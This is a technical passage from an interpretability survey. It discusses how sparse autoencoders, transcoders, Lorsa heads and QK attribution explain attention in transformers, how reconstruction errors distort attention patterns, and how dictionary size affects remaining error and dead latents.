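In these graphs, the attention layers are exact for the given patterns, so the error nodes belong to the MLPs. The drawback is that an edge between distant latents doesn't show which heads carried the influence. At each layer in between, the influence can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, there are

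$$(H+1)^L$$

possible sequences. For the 12 heads per layer of GPT-2 Small, that is 28,561 sequences over four layers and about 1.8 trillion over eleven, before counting the token positions that a path can visit on the way. A single backward pass through the frozen model computes the sum over all of them cheaply. Splitting that sum into the contributions of separate paths is what becomes impractical. Cross-layer transcoders don't help with this, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

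*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of paths by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In one comparison, five heads were enough to account for the connections under study, while the ordinary model needed more than forty. To cover 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

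Kamath and colleagues left the model alone and used what they call checkpointing. They place latents at every layer, so that each edge in the graph crosses at most one attention layer. Several heads can still share an edge, but there are no chains of heads to untangle, and the contribution of each head is a single term. They tried three ways to do this:

1. Multitoken transcoders, which replace the attention layers.
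2. SAEs on the attention outputs, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs.
3. SAEs on the residual stream at every layer.

With the first two options, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues therefore chose the third. They give no figures for the accumulated error, so readers can't tell how much of it came from the attention layers and how much from the MLPs.

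Residual-stream SAEs have the advantage that each one reconstructs the whole stream from scratch, so the error at layer 20 comes from one SAE rather than adding up over 20 layers. But that one error can be large. In the earlier example of a stream of length 5, suppose a residual-stream SAE leaves an error of length 1. This is larger than the 0.5 left by 25 unrelated errors but smaller than the 2.5 left by 25 aligned ones. The two approaches leave equal errors when the average cosine similarity between the 25 errors is 0.125. By this reasoning, Kamath and colleagues' experience suggests that their errors were at least somewhat aligned, unless their single-layer errors were large.

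Switching from transcoders to SAEs means that attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear. A transcoder bridges the MLP's nonlinearity, but SAEs before and after the MLP leave it in place. The researchers therefore approximate the connection with a gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change at the activations of one prompt. They warn that such attributions may be uninterpretable or hold only for that prompt.

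Error nodes also remain. Kamath and colleagues investigated how the model recognised the correct answer in the multiple-choice question from the previous section. They could trace part of the process, but error nodes obscured what the relevant latents received from other tokens.

Another experiment suggests that residual-stream errors can matter more than attention errors. A team from the AI Safety Camp studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" in the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. Their graphs follow the method of Marks and colleagues and contain SAE latents and error nodes for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Replacing the residual-stream error nodes with their average values damaged performance far more than replacing the attention and MLP error nodes together.

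This doesn't contradict Kamath and colleagues. An attention error is small compared with the residual stream it is added to. Residual-stream error nodes may also restore much of what the attention SAEs lose, but nothing restores it in a graph without those nodes.

Some researchers still replace the attention layers. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* dates the team's complete replacement models, which are used for the Neuronpedia graphs, to February 2026. These models combine Lorsa heads with transcoders for the MLPs, so every attention layer again contributes its own error.

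### What freezing hides in interventions

To check a graph, researchers change a latent in the original model and see whether later latents and the output respond as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns frozen in these experiments too. If the graph has a direct edge from latent A to latent B, changing A nearly always changes B as expected, because the edge is calculated from the same fixed weights and patterns. The experiments are more informative about whether the change continues from B to a third latent and on to the output.

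Effects that depend on changes in attention don't appear at all when attention patterns are held fixed. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N, its graph showed hardly any influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend. Freezing the normalisation similarly hides most of what is done by the dense latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found to affect the model's confidence, because those latents work largely through the divisor.

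Kamath and colleagues found a larger effect in the text about Aunt Sally. They weakened the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" at the word "Sally", but only in the input that certain heads use to decide where to attend. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering.

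They attribute this to later heads compensating. If one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to. They call this the "hydra head" effect and leave a closer study of it to future work. Suppose one head delivers a signal of 1 for "Sally", and a later head supplies 0.6 if that signal is missing. Switching off the first head then removes the whole signal if attention patterns are frozen, but only 0.4 if they are free to change. The frozen experiment measures what the head contributed on this prompt, and the free one measures how much the model depends on it.

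The same applies to information that an SAE misses. If a reconstruction drops the name from one layer's output, a later head may copy it again from the original token, and a calculation with frozen patterns would then overstate the damage. Freezing the patterns can also understate the damage. In the two-token head from the first section, scores of 0.85 and 0 gave the pattern (0.7, 0.3). If the reconstruction drops the part of the stream that produced the 0.85, both scores become 0 and the head splits its attention evenly. The frozen calculation would still use (0.7, 0.3), so it would leave out the extra copying from the wrong token.

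## Rebuilding attention patterns from sparse features

Holding attention patterns fixed does not explain why a head attends where it does. Explaining this requires rebuilding the attention scores from the same latents that describe the rest of the computation. Anything the latents miss then distorts the scores as well as the content the head copies. This error enters each score twice because a score is the dot product of two vectors, the query and the key.

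### Which parts of a score contain error

Suppose a residual-stream SAE describes the input of an attention layer. At every position, the stream is a sum of latents, a bias and an error:

$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(x_t)\,d_i + b + \varepsilon_t = \hat{x}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Write $W_{QK}$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The score between query position $t$ and key position $j$ is then, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$,

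$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \hat{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j + \hat{x}_t^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_t^\top W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j + \varepsilon_t^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_j$$

The last three terms contain error. The first splits into terms that involve the bias and one term for each pair of latents, $f_i(x_t)\,f_k(x_j)\,d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_k$. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. With 50 active latents at each position, a single attention score in one head has 2,500 such pairs, so they sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

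| Query side | Key latents | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | No error | No error | Contains error |
| Bias | No error | No error | Contains error |
| Error | Contains error | Contains error | Contains error |

The terms in the key-bias column hardly affect the attention pattern. They are the same for every attended token, apart from differences in normalisation and any rotary embedding, and adding the same number to all scores leaves a softmax unchanged. The query bias can affect the pattern, because its product with the key latents varies from token to token.

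Suppose a score of 6 comes entirely from one match between a query component and a key component, and the SAE keeps 90% of each. The latents then account for 0.9 · 0.9 · 6 = 4.86. The two mixed terms contribute 0.54 each, and the product of the two errors contributes 0.06. The missing tenth of each component makes up 1% of its squared length, so an SAE can have a nearly perfect FVU and still lose 19% of the score.

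### How the softmax responds

For small changes in the scores, the weight on token $i$ changes by

$$\delta a_i = a_i\Big(\delta s_i - \sum_j a_j\,\delta s_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average score change, weighted by the attention pattern, so a token gains weight only if its score change exceeds that average. If only one score changes, the formula reduces to $a_i(1-a_i)\,\delta s_i$. The token's weight changes most when it has half the weight, and barely changes when it has nearly all the weight or nearly none.

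A drop from 6 to 4.86 is too large for this approximation. The exact new weight is

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i\,e^{\delta s_i}}{\sum_j a_j\,e^{\delta s_j}}$$

If every rival token has a score of 0, the same error has very different effects depending on the number of rivals:

| Rivals | Weight at score 6 | Weight at score 4.86 | Copied content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 30% |
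| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 60% |

A model could use higher scores in long contexts to keep its attention focused. With 1,000 competing tokens, a weight of 0.98 requires a score of 10.6. If a reconstruction keeps 81% of that score, the score drops to 8.6 and the weight to 0.84, compared with 0.93 in the short context. The same relative error therefore lowers the weight more in a long context, even if the head is equally focused.

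Errors that average to zero can also change the attention pattern. Suppose the main token's score of 6 is correct, but the reconstruction raises half of the other tokens' scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the increases outweigh the decreases, and the average exponentiated score of the other tokens grows by a factor of 1.54. With 1,000 other tokens, the weight on the main token drops from 0.29 to 0.21. With ten, it drops only from 0.98 to 0.96.

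Many errors in attention scores barely affect the attention pattern. If a head puts 0.98 of its weight on one token, moving another token's score from 0 to −5 changes almost nothing. A dictionary that minimises squared error on queries and keys still uses latents to represent such differences.

### Explaining scores by pairs of features

In the text about Aunt Sally, QK attribution recovers both steps of the induction. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend back to "Aunt" because "first name" latents on the query side match "title preceding a name" latents on the key side. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is marked as the name of an aunt or uncle.

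The key in the second step therefore depends on what an earlier attention layer wrote. If a reconstruction of that layer's output omits the mark on "Sally", this copying error also causes an error in the later heads' keys, which lose part of the signal that makes those heads attend to "Sally". In the experiment from the previous section, weakening this mark was enough to stop the model from repeating "Sally".

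Several matches often contribute independently to an attention score. In a version of the text with "Aunt Mary Sue", latents for "Mary" on the query side match latents for "token after Mary" on the key side, and latents for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between the two matches are weak, so no single pair of directions can describe what the heads match.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important key-side latents mark a correct answer. Part of their effect comes from the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers regardless of the current token. Query latents that signal a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" latents on option B and adding them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

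It is less clear why the model marks an answer as correct. The "correct answer" latents seemed to combine latents on the same token, for 1945 as the year the war ended, with latents in the question, for the end of the war. The question latents reach the answer through attention, where error nodes blocked the trace. QK attribution had explained why the heads attended to B, but only in terms of a "correct answer" latent whose origin was partly hidden.

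The method also explained the yellow banana example, where different heads had carried the information depending on the colour. In one group of heads, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score and pairing "red" with "banana" lowers it. A second group does the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" latent and adding a "red" one on the query side moved attention from the first group to the second and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct, apparently by checking whether the numbers fit a sequence that rises by five, without first computing the sum.

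These explanations leave out position. In a model with rotary embeddings, the score depends on the distance between two tokens, but no latent needs to represent that distance. In the earlier example with a rotation of 10° per position, a match that contributes 0.5 at a distance of six tokens contributes 0 at a distance of nine, since cos 90° = 0. We can still calculate every term exactly by including the rotation, but the terms would list the same pair of latents in both cases, and their labels wouldn't explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues point out that if a text contains several titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent one, but they leave the question of position open.

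Another gap is competition between tokens. A score of 6 can give a weight of 0.98 or 0.29, depending on the other tokens' scores, even when the terms that add up to 6 are identical. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every rival token, including negative ones, but they have to identify the rivals that mattered by hand. A possible remedy, based on the softmax formula, is to subtract from each term its average over all tokens, weighted by the attention pattern. Ranking the terms by the remainder would show which ones distinguish a token from its rivals, but the ranking would be accurate only for small changes in the terms.

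They do not report how much of a typical score comes from terms that contain error. Sorting the terms by size can hide this share, because the error might appear as a single large term or as many small products with latents. The share would be easy to compute from existing SAEs and would show whether these examples are typical or among the clearest.

### Training dictionaries on the pattern

Residual-stream SAEs learn to rebuild the whole stream, most of which may be irrelevant to where a layer attends. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 Small instead trained dictionaries to rebuild the attention patterns. One dictionary predicts the queries of all heads in the layer from the residual stream, and the other predicts the keys. The main loss is the KL divergence between the original and rebuilt attention patterns, so errors that the softmax removes add almost nothing to it.

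Each dictionary had 2,400 latents, of which 14 to 20 were active on an average token. The rebuilt patterns looked accurate in layers 2, 6 and 10, and inserting them into the model preserved nearly all of its performance relative to removing the pattern. Removing the pattern is a weak baseline because it did only moderate harm, the same small-denominator problem that affects the loss recovered metric.

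For comparison, the experimenters briefly tried dictionaries that minimise squared error on the queries and keys. These needed about 16,000 latents to produce comparably good patterns. The test was informal, and better training might have narrowed the gap. But the result fits the softmax calculation, and it suggests that much of the variation in queries and keys is inherited from the residual stream and doesn't affect attention.

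Two sparse dictionaries still don't show which pairs of query and key latents matter. With 2,400 latents in each dictionary and 12 heads, there are about 69 million possible combinations. In a second stage, the experimenters trained a mask that switches combinations off, with a penalty on those that remain. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

That reduction is less dramatic than it sounds because 80% to 95% of the latents in both dictionaries were dead. Only 0.25% to 4% of the combinations paired two live latents, and about 1% to 30% of those remained. Still, a few hundred live latents on each side, far fewer than a residual-stream SAE normally has, were enough for accurate patterns.

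Some of the surviving pairs match earlier findings about GPT-2. In layer 10, a key latent for names interacts with several query latents, one of which is active on titles that usually precede a name. The experimenters suggest that heads which all seem to copy names may respond to different cues, which would explain why the model has several of them.

The latents were also denser than those of residual-stream SAEs. One very dense query latent interacted strongly with a key latent active only on the marker that opens each text. The query latent seems to signal the head to use the first token as an attention sink. If an ordinary SAE drops this dense signal, the scores for the first token fall, and the head may copy from other tokens when it should be inactive.

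### Pairing each query feature with one key feature

Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter form that needs no mask. In QK diagonalisation, each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

$$\hat{s}_{t,j} = \sum_i q_i(x_t)\,k_i(x_j)$$

Each pair then represents one reason to attend, such as a title attending to a name. One encoder computes the $q_i$ from a head's query vectors, another computes the $k_i$ from its key vectors, and a softmax turns the summed scores into an attention pattern. Training minimises the squared error of this pattern plus several sparsity penalties. In some versions, all heads in a layer share one set of pairs, and learned weights determine how much each pair affects each head.

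The researchers struggled to reach a normalised error of about 0.25 while keeping the number of active pairs well below the head dimension. If that figure is relative to the squared length of the pattern, 0.25 is still a large error. For example, if a head should put all its weight on one token but puts 0.35 of it on another, the error is 0.35² + 0.35² ≈ 0.25.

Adding more pairs didn't help. In almost every version, about 1,000 pairs related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The others were usually dead when the method handled one head at a time. When it handled several, many of the others stayed active but cancelled out, half raising the scores and half lowering them, which made the description less sparse but no more accurate. The researchers found this puzzling, and suspect that a reasonable number of such pairs may not be able to reproduce attention patterns.

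Induction shows why, because an induction head has to match "the current token is X" against "the previous token was X" for every X in the vocabulary. A head with 64 dimensions does this with one pair of matrices, whereas diagonalisation needs a separate pair for each X or for each group of similar tokens. The "board" latent had the same problem, but it concerned what the head copies rather than where it attends. Consistent with this, some of the pairs that the method found covered many tokens at once, such as surnames, syllables that begin with C or K, or words for directions.

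The GPT-2 experiment had better results, perhaps because any query latent could interact with any key latent. But it also used a different loss, and its main test measured the effect on the model's predictions rather than the squared error of the pattern. So we can't tell from the two sets of results how much the pairing rule worsens reconstruction. Jermyn and colleagues moved on to features with several dimensions on each side, whose scores are dot products of small vectors. These should suit induction better, though a single feature that matches thousands of tokens is harder to describe.

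### Attention layers that learn new patterns

The methods described so far are designed to reproduce the model's own attention patterns. Another approach trains a new attention layer with many simple heads to predict the original layer's output, and the new heads learn their own attention patterns.

Jermyn and colleagues first tried this with what they call an attention replacement layer. Their penalty was meant to make each new head as simple as possible without breaking up behaviours that belong together:

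$$\big[\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It equals the matrix's rank when all the nonzero singular values are 1. $W_{OV}$ stands for $W_O W_V$.

Suppose a layer completes ten unrelated phrases like "keep … in mind", each of which needs one direction in each circuit. Ten separate heads have a total penalty of 10, whereas one head with ten directions in each circuit has a penalty of $100^\beta$, or about 32 when $\beta = 0.75$. Separate heads therefore have the lower penalty. Now suppose an induction head matches along ten directions and copies along another ten, and every match has to work with every kind of copied content. One head again has a penalty of about 32. Splitting it into simple heads would take one for each of the 100 combinations and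 raise the penalty to 100, so the head is not split.

Some heads in the new layer learned fixed phrases and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers blame this on their training setup, which they could not scale or tune well, and still think the approach could work.

Lorsa, which He and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, made it practical by simplifying only the copying. Besides writing along a single direction, each narrow head reads only one, but its queries and keys keep the full dimension of an original head. Groups of narrow heads also share their query and key weights:

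| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate attention patterns in Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 256 |

He and colleagues found limits to this sharing. Performance dropped sharply when they reduced the dimension of the queries and keys below that of the original heads, and it also dropped when there were fewer separate patterns than original heads. They suggest the first result may mean that attention units match several features at once, and give induction as an example. The name search in "Aunt Mary Sue" was a similar case. Together with the trouble in QK diagonalisation, these results are fairly good evidence that a short list of single-direction matches can't replace a head's queries and keys.

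Lorsa sparsifies what a head copies but not where it attends. Its queries and keys read the whole residual stream, and explaining them takes a second step. In this step, He and colleagues remove one SAE latent from the stream at a time, recompute the attention pattern and use KL divergence to measure how much it changes. This counts only changes that survive the softmax. For a Lorsa head that copies "you" by induction, the important latents on the query side mark the current token. On the key side, they mark that same token as the previous token, and they also mark "you" itself. The shared token is a word like "thank" or "with" that often comes before "you".

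Lorsa's learned attention patterns may differ from the model's. Lorsa is trained only to match outputs, so in the earlier three-token example it could learn either pattern, since both give the same output. A rule that works across millions of texts can't rely on many such coincidences, but low output error alone doesn't rule them out. Error rises slightly when Lorsa uses the original query and key weights, which shows that its learned weights aren't a copy of them. It isn't clear whether the learned weights better reflect why the model attends where it does or are just better suited to a sparse layer.

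The usual display of a Lorsa head can also make its attention look more selective than it is. The display shows each token's contribution to the head's activation, which is the token's attention weight multiplied by its value. If a head attends evenly to ten tokens and only one has a nonzero value, the display shows a single source token, even though the head attends equally to the other nine. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, three Lorsa heads together identify the 36 in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Any of the three could get this selectivity from its value direction instead of its attention pattern.

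Lorsa's errors resemble those of SAEs on the same layer. In Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, layers that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the other. In three layers of Pythia-160M, the same was true of individual tokens, and the two methods' error vectors tended to point in similar directions. He and colleagues suggest that both methods may miss extremely rare features, nonlinear structure or dense components.

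An attention SAE encodes the output after the heads have averaged over tokens, while Lorsa starts from the tokens and learns its own averages. If SAE errors came mainly from reading an averaged vector, Lorsa should avoid many of them. The errors they share suggest that the problem is building the output from a limited number of sparse directions, which both methods do. That limit would explain why the rare tokens and dense signals described in earlier sections are missing. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and Lorsa's error was generally larger, so it also adds errors of its own.

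### Replacing every layer

If Lorsa replaces the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLPs, every part of the model has a sparse description. He and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer. They multiplied latents through the query and key weights and found the complete induction circuit, including the latents that determine where the second layer attends. Their early attempts in larger models failed to find Lorsa heads whose output steers the attention of later Lorsa heads.

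OpenMOSS introduced its complete replacement models in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the public graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs list pairs of query and key features, as well as the single features that contributed most to a Lorsa head's attention. According to the labels on Neuronpedia's release, each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active on a token.

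Neither announcement reports how closely the replacement layers match Qwen3's outputs, or how often the complete replacement predicts the same next token as the original. It would be at least as useful to report how much the attention patterns change when Lorsa receives a residual stream distorted by earlier replacement layers instead of the original stream. In a graph built for one prompt, error nodes can correct the stream, so the graph may look convincing even if the patterns would change substantially without that correction.

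The closest published figures come from the same group's chess model, where the norm of the replacement errors reached about 0.3 times that of the original output. Attention patterns are easier to rebuild in that model because its input is always 64 squares. With at most 63 competing squares, the weight in the earlier example falls from 0.86 to 0.67, a smaller relative loss than among 1,000 tokens. Lorsa's training texts had 256 tokens for Pythia-160M and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't test very long contexts either.

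Chess makes it possible to check what a Lorsa head responds to. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* compares exact rules for some heads with their activations. One head in layer 5 is active on squares that the player's knight can reach and draws on the knight's own square. The rule was right every time the head was active, but the head was active in only 61% of the cases the rule covers. The researchers think several narrower heads often each cover part of a rule like this. A correct explanation of one head can therefore leave out many of the cases in which the model does the same thing.

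Three chess players also rated how consistent the activations looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lorsa heads scored 3.73, transcoder latents 4.15 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The raters could not see which squares a Lorsa head drew on, so the comparison probably understates how interpretable the heads are. To test a head's role, the researchers removed its contribution and let the rest of the original model run normally. Later layers could change where they attended, so these tests include effects that freezing attention patterns would hide.

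### Making the model's own attention sparser

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes the model itself rather than the way it is described. It trains GPT-2 further, as described in the previous section, so that most connections between tokens have no effect and there is less to explain. The average reductions in heads and token pairs imply nearly five times fewer pairs per remaining head. These averages come from ten graphs on four kinds of simple tasks, such as choosing the right name or completing a comparison between numbers.

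Cross-layer transcoders for both the sparse and the original GPT-2 reached replacement scores above 0.8, so the simpler graphs are not just the result of a worse description of the MLPs. Sparser attention should also make patterns easier to rebuild. If a head has effectively ten candidate tokens rather than 1,000, the same 19% error in a score removes 5% of the copied content instead of 60%. However, the training does not explain why the head attends more to one of those ten tokens than to the others, so the remaining scores still have to be expanded into features, with the same error terms.

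## Whether larger dictionaries close the gaps

Many of the errors described so far seem to come from a shortage of latents. For example, an induction head can copy any of 50,000 tokens, but attention SAEs have latents for only a small share of them. A larger dictionary helps only if the SAE learns to use the extra latents and if one more latent could represent the missing content.

### A power law plus a constant

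Gao and colleagues measured how the error of TopK SAEs depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. For SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-4, each trained to convergence, they fitted the normalised error (the same quantity as FVU) with

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

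The first term is a power law, so multiplying the number of latents by ten always shrinks it by the same factor. The second term does not depend on the dictionary size. These are the values that the formula gives:

| Latents | Power-law part, k = 50 | Total error, k = 50 | Total error, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 16 million | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
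| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The paper's largest SAE had 16 million latents, so the last row is an extrapolation. With 50 active latents, halving the power-law part of the error takes about 46 times as many latents. The constant part is 0.19, already more than half of the total error at a million latents. Quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the constant only to 0.17.

Even where larger dictionaries reduce the error, the reduction overstates how much more they capture. Gao and colleagues note that comparing errors across sizes isn't quite fair, because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Specifying which 50 latents are active takes about 490 bits with 16,384 latents and about 780 bits with a million, so the error would fall somewhat even if the extra latents matched no features of the model.

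The remaining error matters a lot at this site. Inserting the largest SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

### What the constant could mean

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a constant. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure that SAEs describe badly. The extreme case is unstructured noise, where adding latents would hardly reduce the error.

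The constant can't hold at every dictionary size because, as they note, an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent in every direction and reconstruct every vector with one active latent. But if the output of a 64-dimensional head can point anywhere, a dictionary would need more than $10^{32}$ latents to leave at most 10% of the output's squared length in the error with one active latent. In practice, then, the constant represents error that no trainable dictionary removes at a given sparsity.

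Some of the errors from earlier sections should behave like this, such as the content an SAE loses when a head averages over many unrelated tokens. More latents would help only if each represented a whole combination of tokens, and there are far too many combinations to cover. The error from a rare copied token that has no latent belongs in the power-law part instead, because larger dictionaries capture rarer features.

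The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error may also persist in larger dictionaries. Engels and colleagues isolated this part in the residual stream and found that it stayed roughly constant at middle layers as dictionaries grew.

### When features form curved families

This report has so far treated each feature as a single direction, but some properties may form a family that needs several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how such families affect large dictionaries. In its experiments, small SAEs trained on points from a circle could keep lowering their loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

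They treat training as a problem of allocating $N$ latents. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents, the best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, so the latents go to the $N$ most frequent features. If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the reducible loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ describes feature frequencies, unlike the exponent in the formula of Gao and colleagues.)

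Now suppose the features are curved families whose loss falls slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it pays to keep adding latents to common families at the expense of rare ones. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved family among ordinary features took up so much of the dictionary that 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

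Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they do when a feature varies in strength, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained nothing from additional latents. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against real SAEs having this problem.

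The value of $\alpha$ is even less certain. In two SAEs for Gemma 2, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues read this as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, outside the range their model covers. They also looked for clusters of nearly identical directions in residual-stream SAEs and found few. In the SAE they examined more closely, every latent with a nearly identical neighbour had one that was dead.

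Attention outputs may be less prone to this problem. A head multiplies each value vector by an attention weight, so copied content varies in strength, which is the harmless case. If a head splits its attention between two tokens in varying proportions, its output moves along a straight line between the two value vectors, which two latents can reconstruct exactly. Any curvature would have to come from the value vectors.

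Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for effects of curvature in real SAEs by fitting scaling laws to 844 residual-stream SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the estimated curvature of the activations accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error falls with dictionary size.

Curvature and the number of dimensions are strongly correlated in real models, so the researchers also generated artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size, 4,096 latents. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

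This happens because a few latents can combine only into flat pieces. On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.2 along the circle lies about 0.02 from the tangent line. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents cuts this gap to a quarter, but on a ten-dimensional surface, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many latents. An error that would eventually disappear can therefore look constant across every dictionary size researchers can train.

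The evidence from the real SAEs is less clear about the constant. Zaher and colleagues could estimate it at only six layers, where higher curvature went with a larger constant. The wider SAEs in this collection were also trained on more tokens, so the fitted exponents reflect both dictionary size and longer training.

### How few directions attention outputs use

Attention outputs also vary in fewer directions than most other activations, which affects training directly. As the first section mentioned, their effective rank is about 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. To calculate it, Wang and colleagues collect many activation vectors, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the typical size of the variation in each independent direction. Then

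$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If four-dimensional vectors vary equally in every direction, their effective rank is 4. If the singular values are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2.2, although the first direction accounts for 97% of the variance. Variance can therefore be much more concentrated than a moderately low effective rank suggests.

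At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues also measured how keeping only the strongest directions affected the model's predictions. For attention outputs, keeping 39.1% of the dimensions recovered 99% of the loss caused by zeroing the layer. The same recovery required 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

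The pattern has exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream. Attention outputs also had a higher effective rank than the residual stream in Qwen3-8B on computer code. MLP outputs had the highest rank in both cases.

Part of the explanation is the output matrix. The variance of the attention output $o = W_O z$ along a unit direction $e$ is

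$$\text{Var}(e\cdot o) = \lVert v\rVert^2\;\text{Var}(\hat v\cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^\top e, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The output's variance in each direction depends on how much the matrix stretches or shrinks that direction and how much $z$ varies there. In the strongest directions, the output's variance mostly follows that of $z$. In the weakest ones, it drops mainly because the matrix shrinks them.

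Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because heads write into overlapping directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, so they can fill all 4,096 output dimensions only if no two heads overlap. An SAE on $z$ is applied before this compression, so the problem should be milder there.

### Why many latents never activate

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues wrote that dead latents were rarely an issue and plotted activation frequencies for residual-stream SAEs. Wang and colleagues examined the whole collection and found many dead latents in the attention SAEs. SAEs tended to have more dead latents at layers and sites with lower effective rank. The only other SAEs with many dead latents were those on the MLP outputs of the last two layers, which also have a low effective rank.

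Wang and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs of several sizes themselves. Their percentages of dead latents imply these numbers of live latents for the attention output at layer 15:

| Dictionary size | Live latents at L0 = 32 | Live latents at L0 = 64 | Live latents at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5,100 | 9,600 | 13,900 |
| 32,768 | 6,600 | 14,900 | 24,400 |
| 65,536 | 8,400 | 21,300 | 41,200 |

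At an L0 of 32, quadrupling the dictionary size increased the number of live latents by only about 60%, whereas quadrupling L0 in the 32,768-latent dictionary nearly quadrupled it. Enlarging a very sparse attention SAE may therefore mostly add latents that never activate.

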